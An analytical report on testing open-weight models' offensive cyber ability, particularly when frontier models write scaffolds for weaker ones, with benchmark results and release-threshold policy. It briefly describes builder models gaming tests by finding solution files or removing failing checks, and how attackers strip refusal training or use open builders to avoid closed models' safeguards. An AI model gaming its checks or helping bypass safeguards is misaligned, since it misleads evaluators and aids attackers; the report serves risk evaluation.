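The gap between models is much wider when they have to produce a working exploit. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, gave agents 898 known flaws in real software, each with an input that triggered it. An agent succeeded only if it turned the flaw into unauthorised control of the program or system. The main test switched off standard security defences, and the researchers then repeated the successful tasks with defences on:

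| Model | Working exploits, defences off | Still working, defences on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 |

GLM-5.1, the only open-weight model in the test, succeeded on 0.4% of the tasks, compared with 17.5% for Mythos Preview. In Provos's workflow, GLM-5.1 found a flaw unaided. Opus 4.6 also did poorly, although it had matched Mythos Preview's OpenBSD finding in Vidoc Security's tests. Finding a flaw and building a working exploit evidently require different abilities, so a scaffold that brings a weaker model up to frontier level at finding flaws may still leave it far behind at building exploits.

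Some of the gap comes from the test conditions. GLM-5.1 ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and refused 23 tasks on safety grounds. Each task had a two-hour limit, and GLM-5.1 averaged 118 minutes per task, so almost all of its runs must have timed out. Every model had one attempt and no specialised tools. Wang, Schiller and colleagues note that more attempts, better tools or tailored instructions might raise the scores.

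More time alone would not have helped every model. In another test with a six-hour limit, Opus 4.6 reached about 15 successes within 30 minutes and then made almost no progress, while Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after two hours. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after concluding that a flaw could not be exploited. A scaffold can sometimes correct this, as the one Opus 5.5 built for Gemma-4-E4B did on repair tasks. We don't know whether the same correction would produce many more exploits, because nobody has published *ExploitGym* results for a weaker model in a scaffold that a stronger model built.

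AISI's July 2026 comparison of open and closed models supports this, with a wider gap on long tasks than on short ones. AISI used 70 short tasks, each testing a particular cyber skill, and several simulated networks where a model has to plan and carry out an entire attack. The main simulation, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

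On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier, at all four difficulty levels. On the simulated networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. The difference between the two kinds of test was bigger for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which matched Opus 4.5 on short tasks but fell below Sonnet 4.5, a weaker Anthropic model, on the 32-step simulation. In AISI's unpublished tests during 2025, open models trailed by six to ten months.

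AISI treats the results from the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. GLM-5.2 used slightly fewer tokens than any other model to reach step 7, but stalled after step 11. AISI had not looked for a scaffold that suited the open models, so better elicitation might have got GLM-5.2 further, though the results don't show how much further.

Other evaluators have found similar patterns in leading open models. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular found the model stronger on short, well-defined technical tasks than on multi-stage attack scenarios and open-ended research. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Alexander Barry used a combined index from the research group Epoch AI and placed the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind frontier closed models.

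These open models are large. GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion parameters, more than 20 times as many as Gemma-4-31B. A model small enough to run on one consumer graphics card probably reaches its limit much sooner on a long task, though none of these evaluations tested one.

The best open models have also improved quickly. In July 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and AISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shortly before the company released its weights. CAISI (2026) reported that the model was significantly below the latest frontier models at both developing exploits and attacking the 32-step network. Even so, it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, according to the technology news site TechInformed. This was three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so.

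By December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) had reported that the next open-weight Kimi model matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Closed models had also improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a still harder network, with no deliberately planted way in, that both OpenAI models broke into in every completed run. AISI judges that the gap between open and closed models has broadly held.

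Tests by XBOW, a company that automates security testing, suggest that mid-tier models struggled with moderately complex agent tasks until about early 2026 (Johnson, 2026, *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking*). Albert Ziegler, XBOW's head of AI, said that an open model on a long task "would just get lost". By August, mid-tier models could largely complete such tasks, and their prices were low enough for users to run them many times. XBOW's mid-tier includes GLM-5.2 and closed models such as Opus 4.7, so these results do not show that small open models have made the same progress.

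### How errors multiply over a long task

Simple arithmetic shows why a model can do well on short tasks and still fail at long ones. Suppose a task has 32 steps, all of which must succeed. If the model succeeds at each step with probability p, and the steps are independent, then:

Chance of finishing = p³²

If a task has 32 independent steps and all must succeed, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes 3.4% of runs. At 95% it finishes 19.4%, and at 99% it finishes 72.5%. To finish half its runs, it needs to succeed at about 97.9% of steps. Two models with similar success rates on single steps can therefore perform very differently over the whole task.

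A scaffold can help by catching errors and letting the model try again. Suppose it catches a share c of failed steps and allows one retry, which succeeds with the same probability p as the first attempt. The success rate for each step then becomes p + (1 − p) × c × p. The table shows the chance of finishing all 32 steps:

| Success rate per step | No checking | Half of errors caught | All errors caught |
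|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 1.7% | 27.1% |
| 90% | 3.4% | 16.4% | 72.5% |
| 95% | 19.4% | 42.7% | 92.3% |
| 99% | 72.5% | 85.0% | 99.7% |

Perfect checking makes a 90% model as reliable as an unchecked 99% model. If the scaffold misses half the errors, most of that benefit disappears. The weaker model still finishes less often in every column. Perfect checking narrows the gap in completion rates between the 90% and 99% models from about 69 percentage points to 27, but widens the gap between the 80% and 90% models from about 3 points to 45.

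A scaffold can also use ordinary code for some steps, which gives the model fewer chances to fail. If code reliably handled 16 of the 32 steps, a model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time would finish 18.5% of runs instead of 3.4%. Code handled most of the task in the theory-of-mind study by Qian and colleagues. It could do the same in a long task if the builder knew the steps in advance, which is less likely on an unfamiliar network.

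The independence assumption is unrealistic and can make the estimates too high or too low. A model that has misunderstood the situation may repeat its mistake on a retry, so checking would help less than the table suggests. But a model may also do well throughout some runs and badly throughout others, and it would then finish more often than its average success rate per step implies. Agents can also notice and correct some errors without help from the scaffold. Under the simple formula, Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts would correspond to a success rate of about 93% per step, but this figure is only illustrative because the real steps differ in difficulty and one success is very little data.

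Differences in difficulty matter most when the model entirely lacks the skill for one step. It then cannot finish the task, however reliable it is on other steps and however many retries the scaffold allows, unless the scaffold performs that step itself or finds a way around it. Such a model would tend to stop at the same place in every run, while one that makes occasional errors would stop at different places. GLM-5.2's stall could fit the first pattern, but AISI could not identify the cause.

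A user can also repeat the whole task many times with a cheap model. A model that finishes 3.4% of its runs would finish at least one of 20 about half the time, if the runs were independent. AISI estimated that a full 100-million-token run of its simulated attack cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Opus 4.6, at the developers' listed prices. Twenty runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro would cost about $24, less than a third as much as one with Opus 4.6. Repeated runs would help only if the model had some chance of completing every step, and DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than GLM-5.2. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so a failed run wasted only tokens. On a defended network, a failed attempt could alert the defenders and make the next one harder.

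## Whether evaluations should assume help from a frontier model

Under most testing guidance, evaluators should try about as hard as a misuser would. The guidance rarely specifies whether this effort includes having a frontier model write the scaffold, although some of the rules are broad enough to cover it.

### Current practice

Researchers using AISI's elicitation checklist are asked to set a baseline, choose a type of analysis, run a pilot study and keep test data out of the tuning. They also report failed attempts so that colleagues don't repeat them. AISI's summary of the checklist mentions having copies of the tested model criticise each other's work, but not having a stronger model write the scaffold. AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft", and a stronger model writing the scaffold would take over some of the craft. Two teams could then follow the same checklist and get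 different scores because they used different models to write their scaffolds.

Under METR's 2024 guidelines, the scaffold must at least let the model reason step by step, use a command line and keep track of tasks too long for its context. METR gives open release as one reason not to test the model only as supplied. It adds that active elicitation makes it harder for a developer to game a test by tweaking a model to fail the test's tasks while keeping most of the underlying ability.

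METR uses the term "tradeoffs" for failures that are easy to fix for a particular task, but whose fix may not work on others. Testers may correct these failures or, after a reasonable attempt to fix them on the practice tasks, count the remaining ones as real. METR reasons that nobody can feasibly adapt the tools to every possible task. But a model that builds scaffolds can quickly adapt one to a single task, and a misuser with a single purpose needs only that.

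To help set its recommended safety margin, METR (2024) measured how much later work had improved agents based on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It was considering improvements both by the developer and by outsiders who might steal the weights. Open release gives outsiders the same access without theft. METR warned that its choice of tasks may have inflated the estimate, but also that others could probably improve agents much more, especially with access to the weights. A margin based on those experiments would be a poor guide to how much current builders can add.

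More recent guidance comes close to endorsing a builder model. In 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It says that evaluators can improve prompts by hand or with "LLM-based prompt optimisation", and sets no limit on how strong the optimising model may be. However, the document does not cover tests of agents, where scaffolds matter most. For advice on scaffold design, it refers readers to other work, including the draft that NIST opened for comment in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

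The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers have disclosed about their elicitation methods with what the EU's code of practice requires. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported flexible token limits in cyber tests and results from five attempts in some tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These details concern how much computing the model could use, but a reader would also need to know who wrote the scaffold.

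### The EU code and NIST's draft guidance

The EU's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) contains the most demanding wording. It is voluntary, and developers can show compliance with the EU's AI Act in other ways. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's power to enforce the underlying rules was due to begin on 2 August 2026.

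Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art techniques that "minimise the risk of under-elicitation", such as scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning, prompt engineering, and changes to rate limits and run-time compute. At a minimum, they must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the scenario under study. They must also match the model's likely use, including any scaffolds that signatories know others use with similar models.

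As worded, both minimum requirements could cover scaffolds built by frontier models. A misuser who can rent a frontier model can use it for elicitation, and once such scaffolds are common around similar models, they become part of the expected use. The code also lists access to other AI models as a possible source of risk. But it doesn't explicitly require testing with scaffolds built by a stronger model, and signatories write their own risk scenarios. A developer could therefore describe a misuser who works alone with simple tools and test the model on that basis.

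The code requires the safety margin to allow for under-elicitation and for capability gains after the assessment. Signatories must report how they elicited the model and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate their case for accepting the risk. A better scaffold builder could be one of those conditions. Signatories must update the report if such a condition arises, if access to new tools materially changes what the model can do, or if other developments suggest that the assessment was materially inaccurate. A new scaffold builder from another company could therefore require an update, but it would not clearly trigger re-testing under the proposal by Tse and colleagues.

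These provisions will rarely apply to small models. The code concerns risks specific to "high-impact capabilities", which the AI Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The code also has lighter requirements for a model that scores no higher than an accepted reference model on quick benchmarks, if the developer knows of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. Two models with equal scores in one scaffold may gain different amounts from a better one, so this comparison could miss a model that improves unusually well with help.

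The U.S. AI Safety Institute, the part of NIST now called CAISI, published *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) as the second public draft of NIST's guidance on misuse. The draft suggests that developers "maximize model performance on evaluation tasks" by adjusting prompts and scaffolds, fine-tuning, or other means. If a misuser could apply more effort or resources than the evaluators did, the evaluators should "account for that gap when interpreting evaluation results".

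NIST's draft therefore lets testers leave out the frontier model and correct for its absence afterwards, an option the EU code does not clearly offer. The correction is hard to estimate because, in the published security studies, scaffolds or playbooks from stronger models added anywhere from less than one percentage point to 36. In the draft, NIST also asks developers to compare a model with the tools that misusers already have, which is the baseline favoured by people who would count only what a release adds.

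### OpenAI's worst-case study

The main precedent for testing an open model under hostile conditions is OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, which informed the decision to release GPT-OSS. The paper examined how far stronger elicitation could raise the model's scores and how easily someone could apply such elicitation after release.

OpenAI assumed a technically skilled attacker with strong training infrastructure, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. The attacker could train GPT-OSS further but not build a comparable model from scratch. To imitate this attacker, OpenAI applied its best reinforcement learning methods to a version of GPT-OSS-120B that no longer refused requests. It did not study the smaller GPT-OSS-20B separately.

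OpenAI compared the fine-tuned model with three open-weight models and with o3, its leading closed model at the time. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" capability level, at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

In biology, fine-tuned GPT-OSS beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and scored lower than o3 on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

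Further training helped less in cybersecurity. The score on professional-level exercises rose only within the margin of error and stayed below o3's. None of the models completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI concluded that the release would add little to the risk from existing open models. Like Tse and colleagues, it warned that small increases can add up over successive releases, so developers should consider absolute risk too.

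The study describes no scaffold built by another model. The agents used basic browser and terminal tools. OpenAI tried a few additions, such as having GPT-OSS propose several next steps and choose the best, but none of its extra methods for cyber tasks added more than four percentage points. One of those methods used a stronger model for distillation, not to build a scaffold. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS on successful attempts by a precursor of o3. OpenAI acknowledged that its simple scaffolds may have limited the scores.

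Later evidence makes that limitation look more important. Most of GPT-OSS's failures on the cyber tests were general agent failures, such as managing time badly, struggling with tools or abandoning promising approaches. OpenAI saw this as a reason why more cyber training had achieved little. In the later repair study by Lbath and colleagues, Opus 5.5's scaffolds corrected similar failures, and GPT-OSS-120B improved on all three benchmarks. Those tasks were defensive, so the gains do not overturn OpenAI's conclusion about risk, but they suggest that OpenAI found scaffolding ineffective partly because it tried only simple scaffolds.

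OpenAI could not have tested scaffolds written by Opus 5.5, which did not exist in August 2025. But it used o3 to prepare parts of the training and test material, and could have asked o3 to write scaffolds as well. That would have given at least an early estimate of the effect of scaffolds written by a frontier model.

OpenAI also gave extra training only to GPT-OSS. It notes that this underestimates the worst case for the other open models, so the comparison probably overstated what GPT-OSS would add. If a frontier model builds a scaffold only for the new model being tested, the evaluation may likewise overstate what that model adds.

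### Tests of newer open models

Government testers have since examined larger open-weight models, sometimes under tight practical limits. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and testers could run only some of their tests because of how they had to host it before release, according to TechInformed. Their overall estimate of its cyber ability relied on a single benchmark, ExploitBench, so it had a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models. CAISI reported that Kimi K3 scored 32% on that benchmark, higher than GLM-5.2. A frontier model building a scaffold for Kimi K3 would have needed many more trial runs on the same restricted set-up.

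Small models are much cheaper to run, so testers can afford to give them more help than AISI gave the large open models in its July 2026 comparison. A developer about to release a 27-billion-parameter model can run hundreds of trials for a few hundred dollars.

### Reasons to assume help

The strongest reason to assume help from a frontier model is that it is cheap. OpenAI's hypothetical attacker had at least a million dollars for computing, while the two EvoHunt playbooks together cost about $1,400. An evaluation that allows for the million dollars but not the playbooks leaves out the cheaper form of help. It also leaves out the easier one. Fine-tuning requires specialised skills, while a user can get a scaffold by asking a frontier model in ordinary language, as long as the model agrees to write it.

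Fine-tuning can't always replace help from a frontier model, as Gemma-4-E4B's results on repair tasks showed. But fine-tuning may work better where a model lacks knowledge, so a worst-case test that uses only one of these methods could miss capabilities that the other would reveal.

Assisted tests could also help with forecasting. AISI thinks elicitation experiments may be a cheap way to predict future capabilities. A scaffold from today's best builder gives an early indication of what ordinary users may have later, but not an upper bound. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an Alignment Forum essay, calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question".

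Testers don't have to run the full evaluation on every model. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft suggests starting with cheap tests and moving to more expensive ones if the results are inconclusive or point to a risk. This works only if the first test is sensitive enough. For example, a developer who screened Gemma-4-E4B by its PatchBench score with a plain scaffold would have seen a zero, stopped testing, and missed the gain from Opus 5.5's scaffold. A scaffold built by a frontier model in a few rounds would probably make a better first test than a plain one.

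The case for assuming help from a frontier model is weaker in biology and chemistry than in cybersecurity. For biology and chemistry, developers could begin by measuring whether scaffolds built by frontier models help small models at all, using harmless scientific tasks that a computer can grade.

### What assisted tests cost

A proper study costs more than a single scaffold because it needs several comparisons. Suppose a developer tests two models in three risk areas, using three scaffolds built by a frontier model and three built by the tested model itself for each model in each area. That requires 36 scaffolds. Adding one plain scaffold for each model in each area brings the number of scored tests to 42. Each existing public model given the same help for comparison adds another 21 tests.

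Skilled labour may cost more than computing. METR called its elicitation process labour-intensive and hoped that a small, experienced team could complete it within a month. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* describes at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. A builder model can save time on writing and debugging scaffolds, but people still have to check that it hasn't exploited a fault in the test. The international network's guidance lists the usual forms of cheating, including finding solution files left in the test environment and removing checks that fail. A builder that discovers such a shortcut can write it into the scaffold, so that every later run uses it.

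The results also go out of date as builders improve. Repeating the full tests with each new frontier model would be expensive, and most repeats would probably change little. Testers could instead use a fixed set of tasks and a few small models to compare each new builder with the last, and repeat the full tests only after a large improvement. The small models would need to resemble the released ones, since GPT-5.4's playbook helped one Qwen model much more than the other.

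Combining two models in one score makes the result harder to interpret. AISI said it could not precisely separate the effects of scaffold design and model capability in its own tests on cyber tasks. Separating them is even harder when a second model has written code that may solve part of the task. Models also become harder to compare. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends grading all models in the same way, but notes that identical prompts can hide what a particular model can do. Building a separate scaffold for each model should show more of what each one can do, but makes the comparison less direct.

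Testing with a scaffold also creates a security risk, because a scaffold that succeeds on a hazardous task is a working tool for misusing a model that anyone may soon be able to download. OpenAI kept the weights of its fine-tuned models private and described its methods only in general terms. A scaffold is harder to contain than weights because it is so small that even the longer EvoHunt playbook would fit in an email.

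Existing security rules may not cover such a scaffold well. The EU code has detailed measures for protecting unreleased model weights, but a developer no longer has to maintain them for a model once it publishes the weights, which is also when outsiders can start using a leaked scaffold. Testers would need separate rules for storing the scaffold, the records of how the builder revised it, and any successful runs, since someone could reconstruct much of the scaffold from those records.

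Many developers would also have to pay a competitor for access to the frontier model that builds the scaffold. They would be sending hazardous test material to another company, whose model might refuse the work. A tester with special access to a version that refuses less could avoid the refusals, but might overestimate what an ordinary misuser could obtain. Testing with the public version better reflects the help most people can get today.

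### What a report should state

A reader can judge an assisted test only if the report gives five things: the builder, the budget, the held-out tasks, a comparison with a self-built scaffold, and the gain with its uncertainty. EvoHunt was a research project, not a release test, but its published results already supply much of this:

| Item | What EvoHunt's researchers reported |
|---|---|
| Builder | GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, and GLM-5.1 |
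| Budget | One month and about $1,400 for both playbooks, plus typical running costs per case |
| Held-out tasks | 371 flaws published after the training cases, with about a quarter of the projects appearing in both sets |
| Self-built comparison | None for the Qwen models |
| Gain and uncertainty | The gain, with one build of each playbook |

The description of the builder should include its version, reasoning setting and coding agent, and whether its safeguards were on. In the theory-of-mind study, for example, Opus 4.7's effort setting made a large difference. The report should also identify the exact copy of the target model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that different hosts can serve the same model with materially different abilities, for example because some have compressed the weights.

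Testers need to state separate budgets for building the scaffold and for running the target model in it. AISI compared the number of tokens agents needed with the time people took on the same tasks, and found that a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. A failure on a long task may therefore reflect a low running budget rather than the model's ability.

The international network suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and holding out 20–30% for the final score, with two to five additional tasks for early exploration. EvoHunt's split was close to this. Many security benchmarks are too small to divide this way. With 40 tasks, the final test would have only eight to 12, and one more success would raise the score by 8 to 13 percentage points. METR treats a much higher score on the tuning tasks than on the final test as a possible sign of overfitting, so evaluators should report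 both scores.

Comparing scaffolds built by the weaker model itself with those built by the frontier model measures how much the frontier model's help adds. Both builders should have the same budget and sample tasks, because otherwise the difference may come from effort rather than ability. If the scaffold contains much task-specific code, the report should also include a run in which a much weaker model uses it.

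The two main sources of uncertainty in evaluating a builder are the choice of test tasks and variation between builds. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* warns that common methods of reporting benchmark results can confuse different notions of performance or fail to measure uncertainty accurately. For a builder, one notion is how well a particular scaffold performs, which depends on the test tasks chosen. Another is how well the builder's scaffolds usually perform, which takes several builds to estimate because results also vary from one build to the next.

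The report also has to explain what its error bars show. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 used 95% confidence intervals in one chart and standard errors in another, and labelled both. A 95% interval is about twice as wide as a bar showing one standard error on each side, so without labels, readers could think a result is much more certain than it is.

None of this requires publishing the scaffold. The EU code lets signatories remove sensitive details from public summaries while giving the EU's AI Office a fuller report. NIST's draft calls for enough detail to reproduce each evaluation, but allows developers to limit sensitive information to national security authorities.

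### A worked example

Suppose a developer will publish a model's weights only if the model matches no more than 5% of the advisories in EvoHunt's test. The 5% threshold is purely illustrative and does not come from any developer or regulator. Qwen3.6-27B passes without a playbook and fails with either of the two that larger models wrote:

| Playbook | Matches out of 371 | Match rate | 95% confidence interval | Result against 5% |
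|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 2.4% | 1.3% to 4.5% | Pass |
| GPT-5.4's | 19 | 5.1% | 3.3% to 7.9% | Fail |
| GLM-5.1's | 24 | 6.5% | 4.4% to 9.4% | Fail |

The intervals use Wilson's method, which works well for small percentages. For a match rate p, a number of cases n and z = 1.96, the two ends of the interval are:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With GPT-5.4's playbook, the model fails by one match, because 18 matches would have given 4.9%. Even the 6.5% result is not conclusive, because a model with a true match rate of exactly 5% would get 24 or more matches about one time in eight. At an observed rate of 6.5%, the developer would need roughly 850 cases, more than twice as many as EvoHunt used, for the lower end of the interval to rise above 5%.

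The developer therefore has to decide in advance how to treat uncertainty. If release requires the whole interval to lie below 5%, the model passes without a playbook and fails with either playbook. If blocking release requires the whole interval to lie above 5%, the model passes in all three cases. The first rule makes more sense for weights that nobody can recall after release, although it will hold back some models whose true rate is below the threshold.

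The gain from GLM-5.1's playbook is 15 matches, or 4.0 percentage points. If the two sets of runs were independent samples, the 95% interval for the gain would be about 1.1 to 7.2 points. But both sets used the same 371 cases, so a better interval depends on how many advisories the model matched both times. The margin is about ±2.0 points if the model matched all nine original advisories again with the playbook, and about ±3.0 if it matched none of them again. The developer could publish the number matched both times without revealing anything in the playbook.

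These intervals cover only chance in the selection of test cases. They leave out variation between playbook builds, since each playbook was built only once, and any mistakes by GPT-5.4 as judge. They also do not show whether the model needed a stronger builder to cross the threshold. If Qwen3.6-27B could reach 19 matches with a playbook it built itself, the developer would have to count it as over the threshold even if no misuser had access to a frontier model.

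The choice of measure can reverse the result. If only working exploits count, the model scores 2.2% without a playbook, 4.6% with GPT-5.4's and 4.0% with GLM-5.1's, all below a 5% threshold. But the intervals for the two playbook scores extend to 7.2% and 6.6%, so a developer who required the whole interval to be below 5% would still not release the weights.

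## What this means for open-weight release thresholds

Developers can't recall published weights, so a release threshold for an open-weight model has to remain adequate against scaffolds that nobody has built yet. A threshold for a hosted model can be based on existing scaffolds, because the developer can withdraw the model if a better scaffold appears.

### Why weights need a different threshold

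Let S(t) be the highest score that any scaffold available at time t can get from a model, and let T be the threshold. The two kinds of release then follow different rules:

Hosted model: release if S(today) < T, and withdraw if S(t) later reaches T

Open weights: release only if S(t) will stay below T for as long as attackers would use the model

The score S(t) doesn't fall over time, because old scaffolds keep working when better builders appear. For open weights, the score that matters is the one at the end of the model's useful life, which a developer can only forecast. The forecast has to extend to the point when attackers will have something better to use. A large model that leads other open models may be overtaken within months, while a small one that performs unusually well on a laptop could stay useful for longer.

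Suppose a model has some chance of crossing the threshold after release, and that misuse then causes the same damage every month. If the developer would withdraw a hosted model after one month, but published weights would stay useful to attackers for 24 months, the expected damage from publishing the weights is 24 times as large. A developer who would accept a 12% chance of crossing the threshold for a hosted model should then accept only a 0.5% chance for published weights.

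The real ratio is probably smaller. Hosted providers can be slow to notice misuse, as in the case Uren described. If withdrawal took six months, the ratio would be four. Published weights also keep providing benefits for those 24 months. AISI lists several, including private use that sends no data to the developer, adaptation to particular tasks, and a stable base that no provider can change or retire.

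### Three ways to set the threshold

The simplest design applies the threshold to the model's unassisted score, meaning its score in a plain scaffold. The test is cheap to run, and outsiders can easily repeat it. Its main weakness is that models can pass it and still become dangerous in a better scaffold.

A second design adds a margin to the unassisted score to account for the gain a builder would bring, so the developer doesn't have to run a builder. But the same margin has to cover models that gain very different amounts. In the repair study by Lbath and colleagues, the nine gains from Opus 5.5's scaffolds ranged from 10.4 to 36.0 percentage points and averaged about 22.

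The table applies an invented threshold of 25% to three of those nine results, using a margin of 20 points. Repairing flaws isn't dangerous, so the example only illustrates how the designs behave:

| Model and benchmark | Unassisted score | With 20-point margin | Assisted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B, SEC-bench | 4.8% (release) | 24.8% (release) | 40.8% (withhold) |
| Gemma-4-31B, PatchBench | 5.3% (release) | 25.3% (withhold) | 18.5% (release) |
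| GPT-OSS-120B, PatchBench | 16.0% (release) | 36.0% (withhold) | 28.3% (withhold) |

If the assisted score is the right guide, using the unassisted score would wrongly approve the models in the first and third rows. Using the margin would correctly block the third, but would still wrongly approve the first and needlessly block the second. Two of the results with the margin are less than half a point from the threshold, so a slightly different threshold would change them.

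Still, no single margin suits all nine results. A margin large enough to cover the biggest gain would predict a score of 36% for Gemma-4-E4B on PatchBench, where its assisted score was 10.4%. A single multiplier works no better, because assisted scores were between 1.3 and 8.5 times the unassisted ones, and in one case the unassisted score was zero.

The third design applies the threshold to the assisted score, which captures the gain for the particular model. This score can be too low if the builder is a poor match for the target, as GPT-5.4 seems to have been for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in the EvoHunt study. It can be too high if the scaffold's code, rather than the model, completes most of the task, and the developer would then withhold a harmless model because of the builder's skill. The score also reflects only today's builders, so this design needs a margin too, but only for later improvement.

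A developer could combine the designs to save money. A model whose unassisted score is already over the threshold needs no further test. A model also needs none if it would stay under the threshold after the largest gain recorded on similar tasks, plus an allowance for later builders. Only the models in between need testing with a scaffold from a strong builder. With a threshold of 50%, gains of up to 36 points and no extra allowance, any model scoring under 14% could skip this test. With a threshold of 25%, every model under the threshold would need it, because a 36-point gain would take even a score of zero over 25%.

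Blocking harmless models has real downsides. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" that costs nothing beyond the computing needed to run them. Blocking these models would also affect security defenders who can't send their code to an outside company, and the repair results suggest that a small model in a good scaffold could help them.

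Some people in the industry expect restrictions to do much more harm. *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) quotes Harry Godfrey, whose trade group represents nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies, as calling a ban on open models "an existential threat" to hundreds of firms. The technology writer Mike Masnick (2026) argues that holding these models back would damage the wider AI industry. Both were responding to talk in Washington, after the release of Kimi K3, of banning or limiting open models. A capability threshold would affect far fewer models than a ban, and the number would depend on how often it blocked harmless ones.

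### What an attacker gains from a weak open model

An attacker with access to a strong builder could ask it to do the harmful work directly, so the weak open model adds something only if it has an advantage over the builder. It might cost less to run, refuse less often, or work without a provider that could monitor the attacker or cut off access.

The saving on running costs varies, from large in AISI's comparison of open and closed models to slight in the EvoHunt study.

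A more dependable advantage of open-weight models is that they can be run without monitoring. A campaign that would take thousands of sessions on a hosted model might give the frontier model's provider only a few hours of scaffold-building to detect.

The best recent figures on refusals come from Scale AI, which tests models for AI developers and governments. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the company gave six models 1,849 human-written requests for help with cyber misuse. An AI judge recorded a violation when a response was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The most permissive model, an open-weight one, produced violations on 44% of the requests. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%.

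The 44% figure comes from the worst of six models, so it isn't an estimate for open models in general. Each request was a single message, whereas a model in a scaffold may work through hundreds of steps. The measure also mixes willingness with ability, because a weak model that agrees to help may give an answer too vague to count. Once users have a model's weights, they can often remove its refusal training, so its refusal rate at release is a poor guide to its later behavior.

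An attacker who uses a closed model to build the scaffold still faces that model's safeguards. The weak model's permissiveness helps only after the scaffold is written. Using an open builder such as GLM-5.1 could avoid the closed model's safeguards altogether.

A provider can retire a hosted model or tighten its safeguards, but an attacker can keep using a downloaded model and its scaffold unchanged. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that models judged safe separately may not be safe together.

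Attackers already combine ready-made scaffolds with open models. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency largely blamed the spread of attack frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These frameworks are scaffolds originally designed for authorised security testing.

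The NCSC's report does not show that frontier models wrote the frameworks, and Martin's account does not separate attacks that used open models from attacks that used resold access to hosted models. Resold access lets attackers use a strong model without their own account, which makes open weights less of an advantage.

The agency also said the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and the tools didn't let them do anything a typical attacker couldn't. The frameworks searched more quickly and thoroughly than people do, and cost little to run at scale. If the main benefit to attackers is volume, a cheap model that can handle routine steps may be nearly as useful as a much stronger one.

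Existing open models already offer all of these advantages. A new weak model adds to them only if it does something the others can't, such as reaching the same score on cheaper hardware. The fairest comparison is therefore with the best public model that runs on similar hardware.

### When builders improve every open model

A better builder raises the new model's score, and it raises the scores of the open models already released as well. The contribution of a release is the difference between them:

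Added capability = new model's assisted score − best public model's assisted score

If the result is zero or less, the release adds nothing on that measure. Suppose GPT-OSS-120B were the best public model and a developer wanted to release Gemma-4-31B. On SEC-bench, Gemma-4-31B trails by 14.0 points in a plain scaffold and by 14.1 points when Opus 5.5 builds scaffolds for both. Either way, releasing it would not raise the best available score, although it would help people whose hardware can't run the larger model. Opus 5.5's scaffolding, however, raises the best score anyone could reach with open weights from 59.5% to 91.8% with no new release.

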